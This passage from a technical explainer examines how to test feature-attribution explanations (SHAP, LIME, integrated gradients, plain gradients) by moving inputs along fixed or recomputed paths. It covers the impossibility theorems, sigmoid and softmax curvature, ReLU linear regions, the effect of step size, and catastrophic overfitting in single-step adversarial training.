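With a single feature, both reduce to f(x) − f(b). With 1.5 litres of extra water, the plant's survival probability is 0.349, compared with 0.269 at the baseline of no extra water, so water gets a share of +0.080. The slope at 1.5 litres is −0.114 per litre, because the plant is already past its optimum. The share correctly measures the difference from the baseline, but a tester who reads the positive share as "add water" and adds half a litre will see the probability fall back to 0.269.

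An attribution can have the wrong sign even when the model is linear. For the loan applicant whose income is 0.3 below average, income contributes 1.6 × (−0.3) = −0.48 to the logit, although more income would raise it. The contribution is negative because the applicant's income is below the baseline. The bins in default LIME cause the same problem.

Amparore and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each Shapley value by the feature's distance from its baseline before they compute prescriptivity. For the applicant's income, this gives −0.48/−0.3 = 1.6, the correct slope. For the plant, it gives 0.080/1.5 = +0.053 per litre, which still has the wrong sign. The result is an average rate between the baseline and the input, so it correctly predicts the effect of removing the extra water but not of adding more. The division is impossible if a feature is at its baseline.

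White and Garcez reject the conversion. They left SHAP out of their comparison because SHAP values treat each feature as either known or unknown, so they cannot estimate the effect of changing a numerical feature by a given amount. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) makes the same objection. By this standard, the grey patches in REVEL test Shapley values better than steps along a direction, since removing a patch returns a feature to a baseline.

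### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The plant example shows that a feature's share can mislead about one model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a rich enough class of models, shares do not reliably indicate what happens when a feature moves. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

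The user wants to distinguish two behaviours of the model within a distance δ of the input's value for one feature, for example rising and falling. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values further than δ from it.
- The class of possible models includes functions that follow either behaviour near the input and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

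Suppose the user applies any rule that decides between "rising" and "falling" from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity its chance of recognising a falling one, each for the worst model of its kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

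The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it far away, where the baseline lies, until the share takes any desired value. In the plant example, suppose the model stays the same around 1.5 litres but its output at zero litres rises from 0.269 to 0.6. The share of water then changes from +0.080 to −0.251, while the effect of the next drop stays the same. A rising model and a falling model can therefore receive identical shares, and the user cannot tell them apart. Dividing by the distance from the baseline does not help, because the theorem covers any rule. The theorem assumes outputs of unlimited size, which suits logits better than probabilities, but the plant example works with outputs between 0 and 1.

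This is a worst case, like the result of Günther and colleagues on gradients, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for baselines whose average xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the share has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They also argue that the gradient is reliable for small enough moves. But their formal statement uses one distance for a whole class of models, which requires a bound on curvature like the M used for the plant.

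To see whether attributions do as badly on trained networks as in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test inputs. They moved each input a short way along one feature at a time, in 20 even steps within 10% of the feature's range on either side, and compared the average output above the original value with the average below. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted which average was higher little better than chance. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

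Their prediction rule used the raw share without dividing it by the distance from the baseline. Some of the errors on tabular data may therefore come from the sign trap in the loan example, which the conversion in LEAF would have removed. The experiment shows that raw shares are poor directions, but not how well converted shares would have done on the same networks.

One can defend Shapley values by accepting the theorem but denying that the values were ever meant as directions. Gaudel and colleagues take roughly this position when they call SHAP and LIME complementary, since LIME approximates a gradient and SHAP accounts for a difference from a baseline. The defence works only for users who want that difference explained. A later theorem about rankings of features rather than directions, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), holds that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete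 at once when features are strongly correlated.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to find out what happens if a feature changes. A probability path along the feature does this without needing an attribution to choose the direction.

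## What the shape of a probability path shows about local linearity

Whether the direction comes from a gradient, a surrogate or a single feature, the sigmoid can bend the probability curve even when the logit is straight, as in the loan example. A bend alone therefore doesn't show that the model is not locally linear. Suppose the logit starts at −2 and rises by 1 for every unit moved. The class probability is 0.12 at the start and 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 after each of the next four units. The first and fourth units each add 0.15, while the second and third each add 0.23, although every unit has the same effect on the logit.

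### The model's curvature and the sigmoid's

Let z(t) be the logit after a move of distance t along the path, and p(t) = σ(z(t)) the class probability. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the probability changes at the rate

p′ = p(1 − p) z′

To get the curvature, differentiate once more. The derivative of p(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)p′, and substituting the first formula for p′ gives

p″ = p(1 − p) [z″ + (1 − 2p)(z′)²]

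The first term in the brackets, z″, is the model's own curvature along the path. The second comes from passing the logit through the sigmoid, and it bends the curve upwards when the probability is below 0.5 and downwards when it is above. If the logit is a straight line with a slope of 1, this bending is strongest at probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.79.

The two terms can also cancel. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 lie on a straight line, but their logits are −2.20, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.20. The logit rises by 1.35 in each of the first and last steps but by only 0.85 in each of the middle two, so this model is not linear even though its probability path is straight.

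A tester should therefore judge linearity from the logit. With two classes, the tester can compute the logit from the probability as z = ln(p/(1 − p)), but the probability needs enough decimal places. A probability reported as 0.999 could come from any logit between about 6.5 and 7.6, a range wider than one step of the path above.

### Straight logits with more than two classes

With softmax, the formula still holds if z stands for the log-odds of the chosen class c against all the others combined:

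ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − ln Σ_{k≠c} e^(z_k)

These log-odds can bend even if every logit changes linearly along the path. Their second derivative is then minus the variance of the other classes' logit slopes, with each class weighted by its share of the remaining probability. A variance can't be negative, so the log-odds either stay straight or bend downwards.

The effect can be large enough to make the probability rise and then fall. In a hypothetical model with three classes, the logit of class c takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the path. One rival's logit stays at 1, and the other's goes from −4 to −1, 2 and 5. The probability of class c is then 0.27, 0.47, 0.42 and 0.12. It falls after the second step because the second rival's logit, which starts much lower, rises faster than that of class c, even though all three logits change linearly.

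Something similar can happen in language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers steer such a model by adding a direction to its internal representation, and the steering strength corresponds to the distance moved. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how each token's probability depends on that strength, assuming that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. As the strength grows, some probabilities only rise or only fall. The probabilities of tokens unrelated to the target concept start to fall while those of target tokens are still rising. A tester who tracked one of these unrelated tokens could mistake competition between tokens for nonlinearity in the model.

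Comparing two classes at a time avoids this mistake. The logarithm of p_c/p_k equals z_c − z_k, which is linear along the path whenever both logits are. The subtraction also cancels any amount the model adds equally to every logit.

### Shapes and their possible causes

Each row of the table gives five evenly spaced readings from an invented model with two classes.

| Shape of the path | Logit | Class probability |
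|---|---|---|
| Steady S-curve | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.119, 0.269, 0.500, 0.731, 0.881 |
| Plateau near 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.731, 0.953, 0.993, 0.999, 1.000 |
| Plateau in the middle | −2, −0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.119, 0.378, 0.599, 0.622, 0.622 |
| Rise, then fall | −1, −0.5, −1, −2.5, −5 | 0.269, 0.378, 0.269, 0.076, 0.007 |
| Kink | −2, −1.5, −1, 1, 3 | 0.119, 0.182, 0.269, 0.731, 0.953 |
| Flat start near 0 | −7, −5, −3, −1, 1 | 0.001, 0.007, 0.047, 0.269, 0.731 |
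| Flat start in the middle | −1, −1, −1, 0.5, 2 | 0.269, 0.269, 0.269, 0.622, 0.881 |

A steady S-curve is consistent with a straight logit but doesn't prove that the logit is straight, because slightly bent logits produce similar-looking curves. It also isn't evidence that the explanation is right. The faulty loan explanation, which has the wrong sign for debt, also produces a perfectly straight logit, but that logit rises by 0.56 per unit of distance, compared with 2 along the correct direction.

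Plateaus at different probabilities have different causes. Near 1, the probability has almost no room to rise, so it can level off even if the logit is still climbing as fast as before. Near 0.5, the sigmoid is steepest, so a two-class path can level off there only if the logit does too. Saturation therefore cannot explain why the lesion probability of one of the brain scans that Fontanella and colleagues moved never fell below 0.51.

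If the probability in a two-class problem rises and then falls along the path, the logit does too, because the sigmoid always increases with its input. The logit therefore cannot be linear over the whole path, but the peak doesn't show where it stopped being linear. The readings in the table come from the earlier plant example, where the logit bends from the first drop of extra water. Another model's logit could be straight until just before the peak.

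The sigmoid is smooth, so a sudden change of slope must come from the logit. But readings one unit apart are too coarse to separate a true corner from a tight bend, and they locate the change only to within one unit. Decision trees and random forests produce jumps in probability instead of corners.

A probability path can start flat near 0 while the logit rises steadily, just as it can level off near 1. A flat start in the middle of the range means the logit is hardly changing near the input. The direction may still be useful, as with surrogates fitted around the nearest class boundary, but it can't have come from a large gradient.

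### Zero gradients at the centre of a cluster

The gradient can also be exactly zero at an input, which leaves the tester no direction to move it in. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points in a horizontal row. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero, even though moving far enough left or right would change the class.

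Their remedy uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Let q be the probability that the input belongs to some other class than the assigned one. For a small move ε,

q(x + ε) − q(x) ≈ ε·∇q + ½ εᵀHε

At the centre, the gradient term is zero, so only the Hessian term remains. Among all moves of a given length, this term is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Applying H to an eigenvector only multiplies it by a number, which is its eigenvalue.

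Suppose a classifier's logit for the middle class is 2 − x₁² and the input is at (0, 0). The class probability there is 0.881 and its gradient is zero. The Hessian of q has an eigenvalue of 0.21 along x₁ and zero along x₂, so x₁ is the direction to follow. After one unit, the class probability has dropped by 0.150, compared with a second-order forecast of 0.105. After two units, the probability is 0.119 and the predicted class has changed.

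The Hessian gives an axis but no orientation, because εᵀHε has the same value for ε and −ε. As Baehrens and colleagues put it, both left and right influence the classification. The probability should fall in both directions along a faithful axis, whereas it is usually expected to rise along an explanation and fall along its opposite.

Where the probability is flat over a whole area, both the gradient and the Hessian are zero. In that case, Baehrens and colleagues widen the windows of their imitator, which helps only if the input is close enough to a class boundary.

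A gradient that is almost zero causes a different problem. Far from their training data, Gaussian process classifiers return to a probability of 0.5. Where the model gives the positive class a low probability, the gradient near the edge of the data can therefore point outwards, away from that class's examples. Baehrens and colleagues consider this harmless because the vectors there are too short to see in a plot. The path test removes that safeguard by scaling every explanation to length 1. Along such a vector, the probability would rise slowly towards 0.5 and level off there, without the path reaching any examples of the positive class.

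### Linear regions in ReLU networks

For many neural networks, we can identify exactly where the logit is linear. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum). A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is a single linear function of the input. The inputs that share a pattern of on and off units form a linear region, which is convex and has flat sides.

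The kink in the table comes from a network with two units:

z(t) = −2.5 + 0.5 × max(0, t + 1) + 1.5 × max(0, t − 2)

At t = 0, only the first unit is on, and the logit rises by 0.5 per unit of distance. At t = 2, the second unit switches on and the slope jumps to 2. The logit is linear on either side of t = 2, while the probability follows part of one S-curve before that point and part of a steeper one after it.

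In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) turn this property into a test that doesn't require moving along the path in small steps. If the end of a path has the same on-off pattern as its start, the network is linear at every point between them, because the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region. A tester can therefore find the end of the first linear stretch by repeatedly halving the interval in which the pattern changes.

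They also give a formula for the distance to the nearest region boundary in any direction, which they call the margin:

margin = the smallest |s_j| / ‖∇s_j‖ over all units j

Here s_j is the weighted sum of unit j. In the network with two units, the distances are 1 and 2, so the margin is 1, the distance for the first unit, which switches off if the input moves backwards to t = −1. The margin is guaranteed even in the least favourable direction, so a particular path can stay straight for longer. The forward path, for example, stays straight for a distance of 2.

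In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) keep only the units that contribute most to a network's response, prove that the remaining sub-network is linear within some distance of the input, and use its gradient to score the input features. The proof covers only the sub-network, so if a tester moves an input along this gradient and runs the full classifier, the logit can stop changing linearly sooner than the sub-network's output or start with a different slope.

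### How far real networks stay straight

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published an early plot of logits along a fixed direction. They took a 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed every pixel by the same amount ε. The sign of each change came from the gradient of the network's training error, so positive values of ε pushed the picture away from its correct class. They used a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear because each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

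"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the logits of all ten classes against ε, in both directions, for one picture of a 4, and describes them as "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network classified the picture as a 4 only in a narrow band around the original. Outside that band, the wrong classifications stayed the same over wide ranges of ε, and the predictions became very extreme once the pictures no longer resembled digits. The plot covers only one picture. Across the whole test set, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with ε = 0.25 (on pixel values between 0 and 1), which also suggests that a gradient can stay useful over a long distance.

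*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests a linear approximation on many individual images. It uses the slopes of the logits at each image to predict the size of the smallest change that would make the network err, then compares this with the actual size. LEAF makes a similar comparison between predicted and actual class boundaries, but here the linear approximation is of the logits. The predictions are most accurate for images that need only a small change.

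The linear regions are far smaller than these results might suggest. Lee and colleagues measured them in an ordinary four-layer ReLU network with 98% accuracy on MNIST. The median margin was 0.0006, the largest was 0.0091, and each of the 10,000 test digits lay in a different linear region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also reports small regions in normally trained networks, based on examples with one hidden layer.

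Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 moves it a distance of 7, which, on the same pixel scale, is over 10,000 times the median margin that Lee and colleagues found. The networks were different and the margin measures only the distance in the least favourable direction, but a gap of this size still needs an explanation. The most likely one is that most crossings hardly change the slope. Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions can have identical slopes. The logit can therefore look almost straight along a path that crosses many boundaries. Once the path leaves a linear region, the logit is no longer guaranteed to be exactly straight, but we can infer little from this about how much it will bend.

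Training can enlarge the regions. Lee and colleagues added a penalty that pushes region boundaries away from the training examples. The median margin rose to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. The gains were smaller in an 18-layer image network whose inputs each contain about 270,000 numbers. Computing margins for this network would have taken too long, so Lee and colleagues compared each photograph's gradient with the gradients at random points nearby. The penalty reduced the median difference by only 6%.

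Large language models show a similar contrast between tiny regions and broad shapes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that moved the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, in a straight line from its state for one prompt to its state for another and measured how much the model's output changed. The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply within a short distance. A typical path crossed one such boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along the way. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, and networks with random weights had none.

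A flat start followed by a sharp rise may therefore be normal for these models, and an explanation computed in the flat part would barely reflect the rise. But these paths led from one prompt to another, so they are evidence about the models' shape and do not test any explanation. If next-token probabilities show the same pattern, it also helps to look at the differences between logits, because a logit that rises in a straight line can produce it. For example, logits of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 give probabilities of 0.000, 0.018, 0.500, 0.982 and 1.000, which barely change at first, rise sharply, then level off.

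### Measuring the bend along one step

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, propose replacing derivatives with actual changes. Their forward marginal effect is the difference that a chosen move Δ makes to the model's prediction f:

forward marginal effect = f(x + Δ) − f(x)

Δ can change several features at once. The result is exact for any model, including decision trees, where a large enough step will cross the jumps in the output. But two readings don't show the curve between them, so a user may wrongly assume that half the move has half the effect.

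To guard against this, Scholbeck and colleagues compare the prediction along the move with a straight line between its two ends:

NLM = 1 − ∫(f − line)² / ∫(f − mean)²

Both integrals run along the move, and "mean" is the average prediction over it. NLM stands for non-linearity measure, although higher values mean a straighter curve. A value of 1 means the prediction follows the line exactly. If the value is below 0, a constant equal to the mean fits the prediction better than the line does, and Scholbeck and colleagues treat such a move as clearly non-linear.

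One of their simulations uses a function that equals x below zero and 5 sin(2x) above. A move from −3 to −1 has a forward effect of 2 and an NLM of 1, so half the move would have half the effect. A move from 1 to 3 takes the function from 4.55 down to −5 and back up to −1.40, for a forward effect of −5.94. The first integral is 29.1 and the second is 18.4, which gives an NLM of 1 − 29.1/18.4 = −0.58. The forward effect is correct for the full move, but it is a poor guide to the effect of any smaller move.

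If f is a class probability, the NLM also depends on how the sigmoid squashes the logit. With the same straight logit of slope 1, a four-unit move that takes the logit from −2 to 2 has an NLM of 0.99 on the probability scale. An equally long move from 0 to 4 has an NLM of only 0.49, because the probability flattens out near 1 in the second half of the path. On the logit scale, both moves have an NLM of exactly 1.

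Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest looking for the largest move with an NLM of at least 0.9. This gives a claim of local linearity with a definite distance and tolerance, and the distance can be large enough to matter in practice. In a support vector machine that predicts house prices in districts of Boston, cutting the crime rate by five points had an average NLM of 0.99 or more in every subgroup they examined. This model predicts prices, not probabilities, so its output does not pass through a sigmoid.

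A high NLM on the logit scale helps to decide whether the model's shape or the explanation is at fault for a wrong prediction. Suppose an explanation implies that the logit will rise by 0.8 per unit, or 1.6 over two units, but it rises by 2 with an NLM of 1. The path is straight, so the explanation must have the wrong slope. An NLM slightly below 1 is less conclusive, because the starting input of a ReLU network may lie in a tiny region with an unusual slope, which would affect the gradient but barely change the NLM of a long path.

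### Straight along one direction, bent along another

At any point on a path, the curvature of the logit along a direction u is uᵀHu, where H is now the Hessian of the logit at that point. For a digit image with 256 pixels, the logit has 32,896 distinct second derivatives at each point, and the path measures one combination of them.

Suppose a model's logit is z = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The logit is linear in each feature separately, so a tester who moved one feature at a time would find no curvature. The gradient at this input is (1, 1), so a path along it changes both features together, and the logit curves upward, from 1 to 2.91 after one unit and 5.83 after two.

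Conversely, a straight path along an explanation does not guarantee that the explanation holds for a user who can only change the features in other proportions. For example, if the logit is z = x₁ + x₂² and the input is (0, 0), the gradient points along x₁ and the logit is linear in that direction at any distance, but it curves as soon as x₂ changes.

Testing random directions helps if the tester records the size of each bend, not just the average of the signed bends. For z = x₁x₂, the logit bends upwards along one diagonal and downwards along the other, so the signed bends average to zero over evenly drawn directions.

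ReLU networks allow a stricter check. Lee and colleagues show that if raising or lowering any single feature by ε leaves the on-off pattern of the network's units unchanged, the network is linear for every combination of changes whose absolute sizes add up to ε or less. For an MNIST digit, this check takes 1,568 runs of the network, two for each pixel. In their ordinary network, the median ε was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, the changes to all the pixels together can add up to little more than one step.

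## How step size changes the verdict

Tiny steps make the test useless for comparing explanations, because the gradient then scores best whatever the model looks like. A tester might choose tiny steps because ordinary networks are exactly linear only over tiny distances. With longer steps, the ranking can reverse.

### Why the gradient wins when steps are tiny

Take a classifier with two features and the logit

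z(x) = −2 + 2x₁ − x₁² + x₂

The input is at the origin, (0, 0), where the class probability is 0.119 and the gradient of the logit is (2, 1).

For any model, let g be the gradient at the input, u = g/‖g‖ the direction of length 1 along it, and v another direction of length 1. The squared distance between u and v can't be negative, so

0 ≤ ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v

It follows that u·v ≤ 1, with equality only if v and u are the same. Multiplying both sides by ‖g‖ gives

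v·g ≤ ‖g‖

This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The left side is the initial rate at which the logit rises as the input moves along v, and the right side is the initial rate along the gradient, so no direction of equal length gives a faster initial rise. In the example, the logit initially rises at 2.24 per unit along the gradient and at 1 per unit along (0, 1), which raises only x₂.

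The same holds for steps of a definite size if the slope along any straight line changes by at most M per unit of distance, the kind of bound used earlier for the plant. With θ as the angle between v and the gradient, the gradient's lead after a step of size h is then at least

h‖g‖(1 − cos θ) − Mh²

This is positive for every step shorter than ‖g‖(1 − cos θ)/M. In the example, M is 2, so the gradient must beat (0, 1) for every step shorter than 0.62.

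When the steps are very short, the test is circular. Only the directional derivative affects the score, and the gradient scores highest because it is by definition the direction in which that derivative is largest. Any other explanation scores ‖g‖ cos θ, where g is the gradient and θ is the angle between the explanation and g. The test therefore measures that angle, which the tester could have computed without moving the input. The angle is useful for judging an explanation meant to estimate the gradient, but it is an unfair measure of a surrogate fitted to a wider region.

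Very small steps can also favor a direction that hardly matters. For example, the logit x₁ + 0.01 sin(500x₂) has the steep, tiny wiggles that Günther and colleagues consider. Its gradient at the origin is (1, 5), which points mostly along x₂, although changing x₂ can never raise the logit by more than 0.01. At a distance of 0.001, moving along the gradient raises the logit by 0.0049, while moving along x₁ alone raises it by 0.001. At a distance of 1, the increases are about 0.2 and 1. From a distance of 0.013 onward, moving along x₁ always raises the logit more.

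### Each measure of length has its own winner

The proof compares directions of equal length, measured so far by straight-line distance (the L2 norm). Other common measures are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single feature, and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. A tester can also divide every feature by its standard deviation before measuring length. For the example's gradient of (2, 1), the table gives the rate at which the logit initially rises per unit of length.

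| Measure of length | Fastest direction | Its rate | Rate along (2, 1) | Rate along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1 |
| L∞ | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| L1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.67 | 1 |
| L2 in standard deviations, if those of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3 | (2, 9) | 3.61 | 2.47 | 3 |

The gradient ranks first only in the first row. Under L∞, the fastest direction changes every feature by the same amount and takes only the signs from the gradient. Under L1, the fastest direction changes only the feature with the steepest slope. In the last row, even (0, 1) beats the original gradient, however small the step, because one standard deviation of x₂ is three units. A tester who computes the gradient in raw units but measures steps in standard deviations can therefore reject a correct gradient.

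### A reversal at a distance of 1.55

With distance t again measured by L2, the logit is −2 + 2.236t − 0.8t² along the gradient and −2 + t along (0, 1). The table gives the class probabilities for these two paths and for a third path, with the gradient recomputed after every half unit.

| Path length | Gradient, fixed | (0, 1), fixed | Gradient, recomputed every 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
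| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The class probabilities along the two fixed-direction paths cross at a length of 1.55. A tester who stops at 1 will prefer the gradient, and one who goes on to 2 will prefer (0, 1), although neither has made a mistake.

The second direction is also a reasonable explanation. Between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, the logit rises and then falls by the same amount, so a surrogate fitted evenly across that range would give all the weight to x₂ and none to x₁, as in the plant example. Those weights are right for the range as a whole, although the gradient is right about the first small change.

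Neither direction is the best at a length of 2, though, since the probability reaches 0.69 along (0.39, 0.92). In this example, at every length above zero, some direction beats the gradient. This doesn't contradict the proof, which shows that the gradient beats any given rival within some distance. That distance shrinks as the rival gets closer to the gradient.

### Step size and path length

The step size on a fixed-direction path determines only where the tester reads the probability curve. Halving it adds readings and leaves the old ones unchanged. But if the readings are too far apart, the tester can miss most of the curve. With a single step of 3 along the gradient, the tester sees the probability fall from 0.12 to 0.08 and misses the rise to 0.39 in between.

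When the direction is recomputed after each step, the step size changes the path. With a total length of 2, a single step along the gradient ends at a probability of 0.33, two steps of 1 end at 0.60, and four steps of 0.5 end at 0.63. As the steps become very small, the final probability approaches 0.65. Shorter steps reach a higher probability because the gradient turns towards x₂ as x₁ approaches 1, and the path follows that turn sooner when the direction is updated more often.

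A high probability at the end of a recomputed path is weak evidence for the explanation at the start. In the four-step path, the original gradient sets the direction for only the first half unit, and three other gradients set it for the rest. The probability falls along the fixed path because the original explanation no longer applies, and recomputing the gradient hides this. A recomputed path is better suited to judging a method that gives the user a new explanation after every change.

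Path length and distance from the input also differ when a path bends. The four-step path has a length of 2 but ends 1.83 from the origin. Along (0, 1), the probability is 0.50 at a distance of 2 but 0.46 at 1.83, so the tester has to decide whether to compare paths at equal length or at equal distance from the input.

### Equal steps and steps proportional to the gradient

There are two common ways to take a recomputed step. With normalised steps, every move has the same length:

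x_{k+1} = x_k + h g_k / ‖g_k‖

With proportional steps, the gradient's own length sets the distance, up to a multiplier η:

x_{k+1} = x_k + η g_k

Steps proportional to the gradient stall where the class probability is nearly flat. Suppose a logit starts at −7 and rises by 2 per unit, and the tester follows the gradient of the class probability with η = 1. The probability starts at 0.0009, where its gradient is so small that the first step covers a distance of only 0.0018. Reaching a probability of 0.5 takes about 280 of these steps, but only seven normalised steps of length 0.5. A tester who allowed 50 proportional steps would report an almost flat probability path, even though the direction was right throughout. Following the gradient of the logit would avoid this stall.

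Normalised steps can't get shorter near a peak, so the path can keep stepping over it. In the earlier plant example, the survival probability peaks at one litre of extra water. Starting from none, with steps of 0.4 litres, the path goes to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 litres, then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2. Both amounts give a probability of 0.373, so the plotted curve looks like a plateau even though the path keeps crossing the maximum of 0.378. Proportional steps with a suitable multiplier would settle at the peak.

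Neither rule works with a decision tree's exact gradient, because it is zero almost everywhere. A step in any direction changes the prediction only if it is long enough to cross a jump, so a tree has a minimum useful step size. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that changing several features together makes crossing a jump more likely.

Proportional steps also make a comparison of two methods depend on the size of their explanations as well as the direction. An explanation with numbers twice as large moves the input twice as far, so it may produce the higher probability curve even if its direction is no better.

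### Han and colleagues on neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and the plain gradient, all fit a linear model to the classifier but differ in the neighbourhood they fit it to and in how they measure error. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradients at many randomly altered copies of the input, and it becomes the plain gradient as the alterations shrink to nothing. Once a tester has chosen a neighbourhood and an error measure, the best explanation is by definition the one fitted to them, which is why the gradient does best at tiny distances.

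Their "no free lunch" theorem draws the consequence. Let f be the classifier's output and G the set of simple models allowed as explanations. Define

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all inputs

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). The proof constructs this second neighbourhood as the straight line from the explained input to the input where the explanation's error is greatest, so it is a fixed-direction path.

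In the worked example, if x₁ can range from 0 to 2, even the best linear explanation is off by 0.5 on the logit scale at some point in that range. The gradient's forecast is too high by 4 at x₁ = 2.

The theorem proves less than its name suggests. The line in the proof leads to the point where the explanation is least accurate, which may be far from the input and need not lie in the direction the explanation gives. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. Otherwise, it rules out an explanation that is right everywhere, but an explanation may still be accurate over all the distances a user cares about.

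In one experiment, Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they set these features to zero, LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and two related methods did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. They found the same pattern for other models and for a credit dataset. This supports the general point that the ranking depends on how the tester alters the input. However, the experiment compared kinds of change rather than step sizes, so it does not show how often a longer step reverses a ranking.

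An explanation can miss curvature along the path even when the size of its neighbourhood matches the path length. In the worked example, SmoothGrad applied to the logit returns (2, 1) at every width, because the altered copies lie evenly on both sides of the input and the effects of curvature cancel. The probability path goes in only one direction, so curvature still affects the probability there.

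Some methods build a distance into the explanation. *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, gives an example with two inputs, (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), where the model has the same slopes of 3 and 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign the first input shares of 2.5 and 3.5 and the second shares of 10 and 6. The two explanations rank the features differently only because the second input is further from the baseline. Choosing baselines from the same linear region restores the ratio of 3 to 1.

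### A full step that hides a failure

Research on adversarial training gives an extreme example of how much a test at a single distance can miss. Developers alter each image to mislead the network, then train the network to classify the altered image correctly. The single-step version changes every pixel once by ε, with signs taken from a single gradient, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with their handwritten 4. The multi-step version takes shorter steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The first corresponds to a path with a fixed direction and the second to a path with a recomputed direction, although here the aim is to make the network stop predicting the correct class.

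Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, studied a known problem in which the network, at some point during training, becomes almost perfect at resisting single full steps but loses all resistance to several short ones. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network still classified one photograph of a dog correctly after the full step, but misclassified it after a shorter step in the same direction.

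To measure this, they took the images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full step, tested 100 points in between, and counted how many images were misclassified at any of them. With single-step training, these failures first appeared in the 22nd pass through the training data, just as resistance to a seven-step attack collapsed. They disappeared between about the 45th and 72nd passes, while resistance recovered, and then both problems returned for good. Networks trained with the multi-step methods never showed these failures.

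The network trained with a single step classified 95.1% of test images correctly after one full step, but only 0.1% after an attack with 50 short steps. A network trained with seven steps classified 51.5% and 40.5% correctly in the same two tests. A tester who measured accuracy only after the full step would have chosen the first network, even though it misclassifies almost every image under the 50-step attack.

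The 50-step attack differs from the full step in direction as well as distance, so this contrast alone does not show that distance is the cause. Kim and colleagues provided better evidence by keeping the single-step direction, checking a few points along it, and training on the nearest one that misled the network. Checking three points raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 0.1% to 33.9%, while training time rose only from 3.2 to 3.9 hours. Shortening the step by the same amount for all images did not prevent the collapse, even when the average length matched that of the successful method, so the right length evidently varied from image to image.

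*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also reports a single-step network that resists the largest change but fails at a smaller one. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that longer training steps make the collapse more likely, and that it occurs first in networks trained on images with large gradients.

These networks had learned to handle one particular distance, so an ordinary classifier is unlikely to behave as oddly. But if an auditor announces a single test distance, the developer could produce the same result. Measuring the class probability along the whole path would reveal this, and when the direction is fixed, each extra measurement takes only one run of the classifier.

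### Paths that find their direction as they go

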